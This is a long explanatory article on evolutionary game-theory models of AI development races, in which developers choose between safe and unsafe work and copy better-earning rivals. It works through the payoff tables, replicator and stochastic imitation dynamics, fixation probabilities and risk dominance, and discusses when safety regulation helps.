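# Short and long races in evolutionary models of safe AI development

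## The question the model was built to answer

Companies, laboratories and governments that compete to be first with a new technology can often save time by skipping safety work. In artificial intelligence (AI), that might mean releasing a system before testing it properly. A regulator can require every competitor to do the safety work. That rule may prevent a disaster, but it may also change nothing, because the competitors would have worked safely anyway, or delay a useful product whose risks were small. The regulator usually has to decide before there is a record of accidents to learn from.

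David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". His remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring choices that a society can later correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with his arguments. The law firm Wiggin, summarising an international expert report on AI safety, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which governments can either act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for better evidence and intervene too late.

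*To Regulate or Not* (2020) describes an idealised race in which developers choose between slow, safe work and fast, unsafe work, and copy whoever does better. The Anh Han of Teesside University, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos in Lisbon, and Tom Lenaerts in Brussels built the model because they saw no easy way to get data on the supposed AI race. They therefore thought theory had to show which races might need a rule at all.

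### The model in words

Two developers work towards the same goal. In every round, each chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe work costs extra and is slower. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, a developer who always works unsafely needs about 67 rounds to make the progress a safe developer makes in 100.

Both developers earn some income during the race from products they can already sell, and the faster one takes the larger share of the market. In each round, someone may discover a developer's unsafe work. Customers then refuse its product, and it earns nothing that round. Whoever finishes first collects a one-off prize, and developers who tie share it.

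Working unsafely is faster, but it risks disaster. A developer that works unsafely throughout the race has some probability of losing everything it gained in it, and one that does so half of the time has half that probability. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into a later version of the game. In that version, a developer gains more from unsafe work in any single round, whatever its rival does, but over the whole race unsafe work raises the risk that the winner suffers a setback.

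Each developer in the 2020 model follows one of three fixed plans rather than deciding afresh every round. Always Safe developers work safely in every round, Always Unsafe developers never do, and Conditionally Safe developers start with safe work and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's plan.

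The main claim is that whether a safety rule helps, does nothing or does harm depends on how soon somebody can win and on the risk of disaster. When a win is close, developers who ignore safety tend to come out ahead and a rule may be necessary, but when it is far off, a regulator would do better under some conditions to encourage risk-taking.

Here, "help" and "harm" refer only to changes in developer welfare, the developers' average payoff, which the 2020 paper calls social welfare. The model includes no bystanders, so a disaster that mainly hurt the public would not enter the calculation.

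### Games, payoffs and imitation

In game theory a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what others do as well as on its own choice. A payoff is the number that stands for what a player gets. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, such as "always work safely" or "copy the rival's last move". Take two developers who choose once, with payoffs invented for the purpose:

| A developer's own choice | Payoff if the rival works safely | Payoff if the rival works unsafely |
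|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 1 |

Unsafe work gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival works safely, 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't). But if both developers choose unsafe work, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had worked safely. A situation in which choices that benefit each player individually leave all of them worse off is called a social dilemma. This one is the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

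Han and his co-authors leave open whether every technology race looks like this table, though much public argument about AI races assumes that it does. In their model the payoffs depend on the speed advantage, the risk and the length of the race, and for some values there is no dilemma. If disaster is unlikely enough and speed valuable enough, two unsafe developers earn more on average than two safe ones, and a rule that forces both to slow down leaves both worse off.

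Classical game theory predicts the outcome of a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The usual justification is that the players reason perfectly, which is a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the theory requires each player to have consistent preferences over infinitely many possible gambles. People in experiments often have inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

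Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players reason perfectly. It began in biology, where the players do not calculate. The statistician R. A. Fisher used the idea in 1930 to explain why many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. When females are in the majority, a male has more grandchildren on average than a female, so a tendency to produce sons spreads. When males are in the majority, the advantage reverses. The numbers therefore settle near equality without any animal intending it. John Maynard Smith and George Price turned this reasoning into a general theory of animal conflict in 1973. Social scientists later adopted the theory, usually using "evolution" to mean cultural change, in which people copy what they see working for others.

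Suppose that developers in a large population meet at random and earn the payoffs in the table above, and that half of them work safely and half unsafely. A safe developer earns 3 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. An unsafe developer earns 5 half of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 3. The population's average payoff is 2.25. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strategy's next share of the population is its current share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. The safe share falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent, then to about 18 per cent, and continues towards zero. The population's average payoff falls towards 1, even though each developer who switched did so because others were earning more.

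The strategy that spreads can differ from the one that would serve everyone best, and an evolutionary model distinguishes the two. The 2020 paper identifies both for every race. If they match, a rule that pushes developers toward a different strategy lowers their welfare, but if they differ, there is a case for intervening.

In continuous time, the rule used in this calculation becomes the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. The equation describes copying as well as biological reproduction. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof that the equation is the limit of a random process in which individuals compare their current payoffs and then keep or change their strategies. The race model represents imitation directly, in a finite population where chance plays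 a part.

Imitation seems a reasonable assumption about AI developers for a first model. Large companies employ people to think about strategy, and they surely calculate more than animals do, but a company can hardly compute its best reply when it doesn't know how long the race will last or how likely a disaster is. Copying the apparent leader is natural in that position. The assumption is less convincing for a race with only three or four serious competitors, where there are few others to copy and each may be watching the rest closely.

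### Where the model came from

Economists have studied races for patents and markets since the 1970s (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016, gave an early formal treatment of the trade-off between speed and safety in AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, determined by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

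If capability varies between 0 and 1, each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and nobody knows how capable any team is, the published formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues considered this increase in risk from added information their most surprising finding.

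They calculated the Nash equilibrium, though they noted in a footnote that one could model a gradual process instead. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) started from this in their research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They object that the earlier model leaves out how teams adapt their strategies over time and how rewards and penalties might change their behaviour. They propose to begin with two players who choose only between safe and unsafe.

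The same agenda explains why, in the later model, the disaster strikes the developer who took the risk. The authors argue that everyone shares the damage from climate change, and that a nuclear power is generally in no direct danger from its own arsenal. In an AI race, by contrast, they expect the winner to gain a large advantage over the others and the risk to fall more on the individual developer. People who worry about global AI catastrophes would reject this substantial assumption, though the authors later checked what happens when competitors share the setback.

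*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a preprint from July 2019, presented a first full version of the model. It already distinguished between near and distant prizes, but concluded only that less outside effort would be needed when the prize was distant, because developers who act safely when others do would keep most of the race safe by themselves. The revised version of January 2020 added the more provocative claim that a regulator might have to promote risk-taking in a long race, and the article published later that year in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* kept it.

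Both preprints call the prize "AI supremacy", and the January title still includes "the race for AI supremacy". The journal article also changed this wording, to "domain supremacy" and "an idealised AI race". "Domain supremacy" fits the model better, since even the first preprint defined the prize as supremacy in a particular domain, and it doesn't suggest that one contest will settle who leads in AI as a whole.

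The authors doubt that there is a single AI race. In an article for a general audience in The Conversation, they describe hundreds of races with different goals, some between companies and some between countries, in areas such as digital marketing and military hardware. They call the quick ones sprints and the slow ones marathons, and advise regulators to focus on the sprints first. The abstract of *To Regulate or Not* refers to an "alleged" race and cites the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that situations people believe to be real have real consequences. For example, a developer who wrongly believes that a rival is about to win may still drop its safety tests.

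The model's set-up is not specific to AI. In their 2019 preprint, Han and colleagues recommend applying the results to any technological race in which reaching the target first brings a large advantage. Drug development could be one such race. A company that cuts corners in its clinical trials might reach the market before a more careful competitor, but it might also lose the product when the side effects come to light.

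### The steps in using the model

To reach a verdict on a particular race, a user works through the following steps. The first step produces the estimates used in all the others.

1. Choose one race, with a definite goal and definite competitors, and write down the payoffs. This requires estimates of the cost of safe work, the speed gained by unsafe work, the income per round, the prize, the number of rounds, the risk of disaster and the chance of detection.
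2. Work out which of the three strategies spreads when developers copy those who earn more.
3. Decide whether the race is short or long by spreading the prize over the rounds needed to win it and comparing the result with the ordinary income of a round.
4. Find the verdict for that kind of race. The user compares the strategy that spreads with the one that gives developers the highest average payoff, and considers intervention only where they differ.
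5. Change the assumptions and repeat the calculation. More competitors, a setback that hits all of them or a longer-lasting penalty for detected unsafe work can each move the boundaries, and a verdict that flips under a small change is a poor basis for a rule.

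## What each developer earns in a race

The model consists of two payoff tables. The first gives a developer's income in a single round. The second gives the developer's average payoff per round over a whole race, including the prize and the risk of disaster. Every later step, including the conclusion about regulation, compares entries in the second table.

Seven numbers go into the tables. *To Regulate or Not* uses these values to illustrate a short race:

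| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Market income available in each round | b | 4 |
| Cost of safe work in each round | c | 1 |
| Speed of unsafe work (safe work has speed 1) | s | 1.5 |
| Prize for finishing first | B | 10,000 |
| Average number of rounds a safe developer needs | W | 100 |
| Chance in each round that someone discovers unsafe work | p_fo | 0.5 |
| Probability that an always-unsafe developer loses everything | p_r | 0.6 |

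The units are arbitrary, and none of the values is estimated from a real industry. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied developers with different numbers of rivals. They kept the same income, cost and prize but varied the speed, the disaster risk and the chance of detection. Both papers publish the formulas and charts of the results, and the individual payoffs for this race can be calculated from the formulas.

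### Income in one round

In each round, the two developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. Two safe developers are equally fast, so each takes half of the market and pays c for its safety work. With b = 4 and c = 1, each earns b/2 − c = 1 per round.

When a safe developer working at speed 1 competes with an unsafe one working at speed s, the safe developer gets 1/(s + 1) of the market and the unsafe developer gets s/(s + 1). When s = 1.5, these shares are 40 and 60 per cent. If somebody notices the unsafe work, the safe developer sells to the whole market instead. The safe developer therefore earns an average of −c + (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b, which is −1 + 0.8 + 2 = 1.8. The unsafe developer pays no cost but earns nothing in rounds when someone discovers its work, so it earns an average of (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1), or 1.2.

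If both developers work unsafely, each is found out independently with probability p_fo. Suppose p_fo is 0.5 and b is 4. In a quarter of the rounds, neither developer is found out and each earns 2. In another quarter, only the rival is found out, and the developer earns the full 4. In the remaining half, the developer is found out and earns nothing. Its average payoff is 1.5 per round, and the general formula is (1 − p_fo²)b/2.

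| Own choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | −c + (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b = 1.8 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) = 1.2 | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 = 1.5 |

The last entry depends on the two discoveries being independent. When Han and his co-authors extend the model to larger groups, they assume for simplicity that an investigation exposes either all the unsafe developers or none. With two developers, that assumption would change the entry to (1 − p_fo)b/2, or 1 instead of 1.5.

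At this level of detection, the better choice in a single round is the opposite of the rival's. Unsafe work earns more against a safe rival (1.2 against 1), and safe work earns more against an unsafe one (1.8 against 1.5), because the safe developer often gets the whole market. Without any detection, unsafe work would always earn more. Safe work would earn 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe work would earn 2.4 and 2. Fernández Domingos and Han used these four payoffs in their experiment with human players.

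Two unsafe developers earn more in a round than two safe ones, with or without detection, because they divide the same market and pay nothing for safety. A single round is therefore not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fernández Domingos and Han classify the round in their experiment as a Deadlock, a game in which the tempting option is also best for both players. Any dilemma in the race must come from the prize and the disaster.

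### From one round to a whole race

To add the prize to the round income, the authors spread it over the rounds that the winner needed.

Two safe developers finish together after W rounds on average, and each receives half of the prize B. This is worth B/(2W), or 50, per round. With the round income of 1, each developer averages 51 per round.

An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize after only W/s rounds, about 67, so the prize is worth sB/W, or 150 per round. Winning the whole prize instead of half doubles its value per round from 50 to 100, and finishing in two thirds of the time raises it to 150. If both developers are unsafe, they tie after W/s rounds and each receives half the prize, which is worth sB/(2W), or 75 per round. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, two unsafe developers therefore do better than two safe ones.

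A disaster wipes out a developer's round income as well as the prize. An Always Unsafe developer avoids disaster with probability 1 − p_r, here 0.4, so its whole payoff is multiplied by this factor. It averages 0.4 × (150 + 1.2), or about 60.5, against a safe rival and 0.4 × (75 + 1.5) = 30.6 against an unsafe rival. An Always Safe developer's payoffs don't include this factor. If it loses to an unsafe rival, it gets only its round income of 1.8.

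When a Conditionally Safe developer meets an Always Safe developer or another Conditionally Safe one, neither makes the first unsafe move, so both work safely throughout and it earns the same as an Always Safe developer. Against an Always Unsafe rival, it works safely in the first round and unsafely in the remaining W/s − 1 rounds. The first round leaves it half a step behind, and because both then advance at the same speed, the rival takes the whole prize.

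In the full table, π_SU is the income per round of a safe developer with an unsafe rival, and π_US is that of an unsafe developer with a safe rival. When both are safe, each earns π_SS per round, and when both are unsafe, each earns π_UU. Each row shows what a developer with that row's strategy earns.

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe | Rival is Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
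| Always Safe | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU | B/(2W) + π_SS |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (s/W)(π_US + (W/s − 1)π_UU)] |
| Conditionally Safe | B/(2W) + π_SS | (s/W)(π_SU + (W/s − 1)π_UU) | B/(2W) + π_SS |

The long entries are averages over the rounds of a race. The expression after the factor s/W adds the payoff from one round of one kind to the payoffs from W/s − 1 rounds of another, and s/W divides that total by the number of rounds.

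### The race in numbers

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe | Rival is Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 1.8 | 51 |
| Always Unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 | 60.6 |
| Conditionally Safe | 51 | 1.5 | 51 |

If both developers work safely, each earns 51. If one switches to unsafe work, its payoff rises to 60.5 and its rival's falls to 1.8. The rival can then raise its payoff to 30.6 by switching too. Neither now gains by returning to safe work alone, and each earns 40 per cent less than when both were safe. The whole race is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when the choice is between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, although the single round is not.

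Most of the collective loss occurs when the first developer cuts corners, which lowers the average of the two developers' payoffs from 51 to about 31. When the second also cuts corners, the average falls only to 30.6. By doing so, the second developer mainly takes back half of the prize from the first.

Copying the rival achieves very little in this race. A Conditionally Safe developer earns 1.5 against an unsafe rival, less than the 1.8 it would have earned by staying safe. The unsafe rival gains slightly from the retaliation, because someone may now discover the retaliator's unsafe work, which would send its customers to the rival. The rival already has a permanent lead when the copying starts, unlike in many repeated games, where the threat of copying deters bad behaviour.

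The result depends heavily on the disaster risk. If the risk were 0.2 instead of 0.6, two unsafe developers would earn 61.2 each, more than two safe ones, and there would be no dilemma. At 0.7, an unsafe developer would earn only 45.4 against a safe rival, so a developer in a safe pair would have no reason to switch. But a developer facing an unsafe rival would still do better by being unsafe, earning 23 rather than 1.8. Both "everyone safe" and "everyone unsafe" would then be Nash equilibria between the two unconditional strategies, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one a population of imitators would reach.

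### Choices built into the tables

Several choices behind these formulas could easily have been different, so anyone applying the model should compare them with the race in question.

- Payoffs are averages per round. An unsafe winner gets credit for finishing early, as if another race of equal value were waiting to begin. Fernández Domingos and Han instead add up the earnings of the whole race. In their experiment two players who always work safely expect 59 each, made up of half of a prize of 100 and an income of 1 in each of nine rounds. Counting totals can change which behaviour pays better.

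- W is the mean of a random length, and there is no fixed finish line. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, specify that after every round there is a constant probability that the race needs another one. For an average of 100 rounds that probability is 0.99, and about half of such races would end within 69 rounds. The payoff formulas use only the average. An unpredictable end matters for behaviour, though, because no developer can work safely until the last round and then sprint. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* likewise hides its length from the players.

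- Disaster strikes only the developer that worked unsafely, and its rival gains nothing from it. A safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 1.8 whether or not the rival's project collapses, and the lost prize goes to nobody. That seems doubtful for many industries, where a careful company could carry on and win after a reckless one had failed. In the worked race, a 60 per cent chance of inheriting a prize of 10,000 after 100 rounds would add roughly 60 per round to the safe developer's payoff. Safe work would then be much the better reply to an unsafe rival.

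- Detection costs one round's income and never the prize. Even if someone discovered the unsafe work in every single round, an unsafe developer would still average 60 against a safe rival, compared with 60.5 at the original level of detection. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues leave detection out of the tables altogether, because the remaining quantities were enough to explain the results in short races. A regulator with the power to disqualify an unsafe winner would create a different game.

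- Speed comes only from skipping safety. No developer has better staff, more computing power or a head start, so a safe developer can never beat an unsafe one. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, a more capable team can win while taking more care than its rivals. The later model also gives the entire prize to whoever is ahead, even by half a step.

- Only average payoffs count. The unsafe developer's 60.5 stands for a 40 per cent chance of 151.2 and a 60 per cent chance of nothing. A company that couldn't survive losing everything might well prefer a certain 51, but the model has no place for that kind of caution.

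### Retaliation without the risk of disaster

One entry in the table doesn't match the description of the model. According to the text of *To Regulate or Not*, the probability of disaster grows in proportion to the share of a developer's moves that are unsafe. A Conditionally Safe developer with an Always Unsafe rival works unsafely in all but the first of about 67 rounds, so its disaster risk should be 98.5 per cent of p_r, or 0.59 in the worked race. But the Conditionally Safe row has no disaster factor. Including it would lower the developer's average from 1.5 to about 0.6 per round.

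Later papers by members of the same group suggest a possible explanation. Both the paper on incentives and Cimpeanu and colleagues describe a risk that rises with the safety omissions of "the winning team(s)". If only winners face the risk, a retaliating developer escapes it by losing the race, and the table is correct as printed. Fernández Domingos and Han state this rule explicitly for their experiment, where only a winner or a tied player can suffer the setback. They point out that a Conditionally Safe player with an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so never faces the risk, and that staying behind on purpose is safer than winning when the risk is high enough.

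A real race may not work this way. If the disaster is a penalty on the winner's product, such as a recall after it has reached the whole market, a loser might escape it. If it is an accident during development, the loser is exposed to it too, and *To Regulate or Not* describes a setback during the race. Whether the loser escapes makes almost no difference in the worked race, because 0.6 and 1.5 are both tiny beside the 30.6 that an Always Unsafe developer earns against the same rival. It matters more in a long race, where round income makes up nearly the whole payoff and the missing factor favours Conditionally Safe.

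## How safe or unsafe development spreads

The payoff table gives a developer's earnings against each kind of rival. Predicting how safe or unsafe development spreads also requires knowing which rivals a developer is likely to meet, and that changes as developers copy one another. Two standard methods account for this. The replicator equation treats the population as so large that chance plays no part, while stochastic imitation follows a limited number of developers, who sometimes copy a worse performer. *To Regulate or Not* uses stochastic imitation, but the replicator equation is simpler, and comparing the two shows where chance matters.

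### The replicator equation and the tipping point

Let x be the share of developers who are Always Safe, and suppose that all the others are Always Unsafe. Developers meet at random, so anyone's rival is safe with probability x. If safe developers earn π_S on average and unsafe ones earn π_U, the replicator equation for the safe share is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_S − π_U).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all developers have the same strategy, because nobody then has anything different to copy.

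In a short race the prize is so large that round income hardly matters. If we leave that income out and measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize per round, the table reduces to four entries. Here q = 1 − p_r is the probability that an Always Unsafe developer avoids disaster.

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | sq | sq/2 |

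A safe developer earns x/2 on average. An unsafe one earns sqx + sq(1 − x)/2, which simplifies to sq(1 + x)/2. If sq is above 1/2, the unsafe developer earns more at every value of x, so unsafe development spreads from any starting mix. If sq is below 1/2, there is a tipping point at x = sq/(1 − sq). Safe development spreads when x is above this value and declines when x is below it.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, a tipping point exists when the disaster risk exceeds two thirds. The last column below repeats the calculation with the per-round income from the worked race (b = 4, c = 1, W = 100, p_fo = 0.5).

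| Disaster risk | Tipping point, prize only | Tipping point, with round income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none, unsafe always spreads | none, unsafe always spreads |
| 0.7 | 82% safe | 79% safe |
| 0.8 | 43% safe | 39% safe |
| 0.9 | 18% safe | 14% safe |

Safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when enough others are already safe. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) call this bistability in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. A population that is all safe or all unsafe is stable, and an unstable mixture lies between these two states.

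The starting mix of safe and unsafe developers then determines the outcome. At a disaster risk of 0.7, a population that begins with 75 per cent safe developers ends up entirely unsafe, while one that begins with 85 per cent ends up entirely safe. Two industries with identical payoffs could therefore reach opposite outcomes if they started with different mixes. The replicator equation can predict which outcome to expect only if somebody knows the initial shares, and that is unlikely for a new technology.

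### Copying with mistakes

Stochastic imitation starts from a population of Z developers, 100 in the paper's calculations. At each step, chance picks one developer and a second one for it to compare itself with. The first then adopts the second's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own))),

where f stands for each developer's average payoff. If the two earn the same, the probability is one half. It rises towards 1 as the other developer's lead grows and falls towards 0 as the other falls behind, but it never quite reaches either. A developer can therefore copy somebody who is doing worse.

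The number β is the selection strength. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence, and a developer copies the other with probability one half. At very high β, a developer almost always copies a better performer and almost never a worse one. For this rule, the race model cites *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006), which took the formula from statistical physics, where it is the Fermi function and β is an inverse temperature. The rule is still common. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) contrasts it with the Moran process, an older model from population genetics in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Under the Fermi rule, the pair is chosen at random, regardless of payoffs, and the developer who makes the comparison may keep its old strategy.

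Suppose that the disaster risk is 0.6 and that one unsafe developer appears among 99 safe ones. The unsafe developer earns 60.5 per round, while the safe ones average about 50.5. With β = 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one switches to unsafe development with probability 0.73. With β = 1 it is almost certain to switch, and with β = 0.001 the probability is only 0.5025.

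Because β multiplies a difference in payoffs, its effect depends on the units of payoff. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. The same β also produces much stronger selection in a short race, where payoffs differ by tens of units, than in a long one, where they differ by fractions of a unit. With β = 0.1, a payoff gap of 0.2 gives a copying probability of 0.505, close to the 0.5 for equal payoffs.

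In a very large population, chance averages out and the Fermi rule produces a smooth change in the shares. Traulsen and colleagues derive its rate as x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_S − π_U)/2]. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that this isn't quite the replicator equation. But the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) always has the same sign as the quantity in brackets, so the same strategy grows under both equations, the tipping point is the same, and only the speed differs.

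### The chance that a newcomer takes over

If developers only copy each other and never try anything new, a finite population always ends up with all developers using the same strategy, because nobody can copy a strategy that has died out. The quantity to calculate is the fixation probability, the chance that a new strategy used by a single developer spreads to everyone else.

Take one safe developer among Z − 1 unsafe ones. When there are j safe developers, the next change in their number is either a gain of one or a loss of one. Let γ_j be the probability of a loss divided by the probability of a gain. Both events require chance to pick one developer of each kind, so that part cancels, and the Fermi rule leaves

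γ_j = e^(−β(P_S(j) − P_U(j))),

where P_S(j) and P_U(j) are the average payoffs of safe and unsafe developers at that point. A value of γ_j below 1 means that the safe group is more likely to grow than to shrink.

Traulsen and Hauert build up the fixation probability from these ratios. The chance of an eventual safe takeover is 0 when there are no safe developers and 1 when all Z are safe. Each additional safe developer raises this chance by some amount, and each increase is γ_j times the one before. The increases must add up to 1, which fixes the size of the first:

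ρ = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(Z−1)).

If payoffs have no influence, every γ is 1 and ρ is 1/Z. A newcomer in a population of 100 then has a 1 per cent chance of taking over by luck alone. This is the baseline for judging any other result.

In the worked race with a disaster risk of 0.6 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a lone unsafe developer a 64 per cent chance of taking over a safe population of 100. It is most likely to be eliminated in the first few steps, when a few mistaken comparisons could still be enough. A lone safe developer in an unsafe population has essentially no chance of taking over.

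Where there is a tipping point, a newcomer's strategy earns less than its rival until it passes that point, so it has to spread that far by luck. At a disaster risk of 0.7, unsafe developers earn less than safe ones until they make up about a fifth of the population. The formula gives an unsafe newcomer in a safe population about a one in 2,600 chance of success. A safe newcomer in an unsafe population would need its strategy to spread by luck to nearly four fifths of developers, and its chance is smaller by a factor of about 10^35. Under the replicator equation, the population can end up all safe or all unsafe, but random imitation strongly favours the unsafe outcome because unsafe development has to spread to far fewer developers before it earns more.

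### Where the population spends its time

The calculation so far covers one newcomer. For a long-run prediction, the model also lets developers occasionally switch to a random strategy instead of copying another developer. Biologists call this mutation, and in an industry it would be experimentation. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) explains that without it, a population that had become uniform would stay uniform forever.

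Han and his co-authors assume that developers very rarely experiment with new strategies. Each new strategy then either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, and *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* notes that at most two strategies are present at once. This simplifies the mathematics because a population of 100 developers with three strategies has 5,151 possible compositions, but only three have to be analysed: everyone Always Safe, everyone Always Unsafe, and everyone Conditionally Safe.

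The population moves among these three states as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next move depends only on the present state. The steps are:

1. Start with everyone following strategy i. A newcomer tries one of the other two strategies, each with probability 1/2.
2. The newcomer's strategy j takes over with its fixation probability ρ_ij. The probability of moving from i to j is therefore T_ij = ρ_ij/2.
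3. If the newcomer fails, the population stays where it was. This has probability T_ii = 1 − Σ T_ij, where the sum covers the two other strategies.
4. Find the shares of time λ that satisfy λ_j = Σ λ_iT_ij for every strategy and add up to 1.

These shares are the stationary distribution, which *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) describes, for a similar chain, as the proportion of time spent in each uniform state in the long run. A 90 per cent frequency of unsafe behaviour in the race paper therefore means that the population behaves unsafely 90 per cent of the time, not that nine in ten developers are unsafe on a given day.

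In the worked race with a disaster risk of 0.6, an unsafe newcomer often takes over either of the two safe populations, but a safe newcomer almost never takes over an unsafe one. The population is therefore Always Unsafe nearly all the time. At a disaster risk of 0.9, safe newcomers tend to take over an unsafe population instead. Once everyone is safe, Always Safe and Conditionally Safe developers earn the same, and each replaces the other with probability 1/100, so the population spends about half its time in each of these states.

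Real companies surely experiment more often than the method allows. For two strategies, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, put the limit for this simplification well below one experiment in Z² steps, which is one in 10,000 for Z = 100 developers. They also remark that people try new strategies fairly often. Two findings make this less of a concern. Antal and colleagues prove that, under the Fermi rule, the more common of two strategies is the same at any rate of experimentation, so long as developers are equally likely to try either. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* and *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies* also report that the simplified chain remains accurate well beyond its strict limit.

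The chain can mislead when each strategy does better while it is rare, because it has no state for a lasting mixture. The single-round payoffs in the worked race favour the rarer strategy in this way. If developers earned only those payoffs, with no prize and no disaster, the replicator equation would settle at a stable mixture of 60 per cent safe and 40 per cent unsafe, but the chain would show the population alternating between uniform states. Traulsen and Hauert explain that, in such games, the average time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with population size. In a large industry, the mixture might be all anyone ever observed. The worked short race doesn't have this problem at any disaster risk, but a long race can, because round income dominates.

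### Risk dominance

Solving the chain takes a computer, but a simple comparison shows which of two strategies more easily replaces the other. The fixation probability of an unsafe newcomer divided by that of a safe one equals the product of all the γ's. Under the Fermi rule, this product is e raised to the power of −β times the sum of the safe developers' payoff advantages over every possible mix, from one safe developer to Z − 1.

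The payoff advantage changes along a straight line as the number of safe developers increases. In a large population, its total over all mixes is therefore positive exactly when it is positive in the middle, where half of the developers are safe. At that point each developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. If Π_SU is what a safe developer earns per round over a whole race with an unsafe rival, and the other payoffs follow the same pattern, safe development spreads more easily when

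Π_SS + Π_SU > Π_US + Π_UU.

A strategy that passes this test is risk-dominant. The term comes from a single game, where a player who has no idea what the rival will do, and so considers both choices equally likely, does better on average with the risk-dominant strategy. That strategy need not be the best one for both players. At a disaster risk of 0.7, safe work earns 51 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while unsafe work earns 45.4 and 23. Unsafe work has the larger total, so it is risk-dominant, although both players would earn more if both worked safely.

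The condition also means that the tipping point lies below one half. If safe developers already earn more in an evenly divided population, the mix at which they start to earn more must contain fewer of them. In the prize-only table the test becomes 1/2 + 0 > sq + sq/2, or sq < 1/3, and putting sq = 1/3 into the tipping-point formula sq/(1 − sq) gives exactly 1/2. Written in terms of the disaster risk, the condition is

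p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the selection threshold for a short race in *To Regulate or Not*, and it equals 0.78 when s = 1.5. The paper finds the same threshold for Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe, because the two safe strategies differ only in round income, which is negligible compared with the prize.

Risk dominance indicates which of the two newcomers is more likely to take over, but both may be less likely to do so than a strategy that spreads by luck alone, which has a chance of 1/Z in a population of size Z. Traulsen and Hauert show that, in a large population with weak selection, a newcomer's chance exceeds 1/Z only if it can reach the tipping point with less than a third of the population. For safe development in a short race, this requires p_r > 1 − 1/(4s), or 0.83 when s = 1.5. When p_r is between 0.78 and 0.83, a safe newcomer is more likely to take over than an unsafe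 one, but less likely than a strategy that spreads by luck.

The test needs a correction in a small population because a developer cannot race against itself. A safe developer therefore meets other safe developers less often than their share of the population suggests, and safe development depends on those meetings for its advantage. Using the exact condition from Antal and colleagues and the full payoffs of the worked race, the disaster risk needed to favour safety is 0.77 for 100 developers, 0.80 for ten and 0.86 for four. With only a few competitors, the risk must therefore be higher before imitation favours safe development, even if developers still race in pairs.

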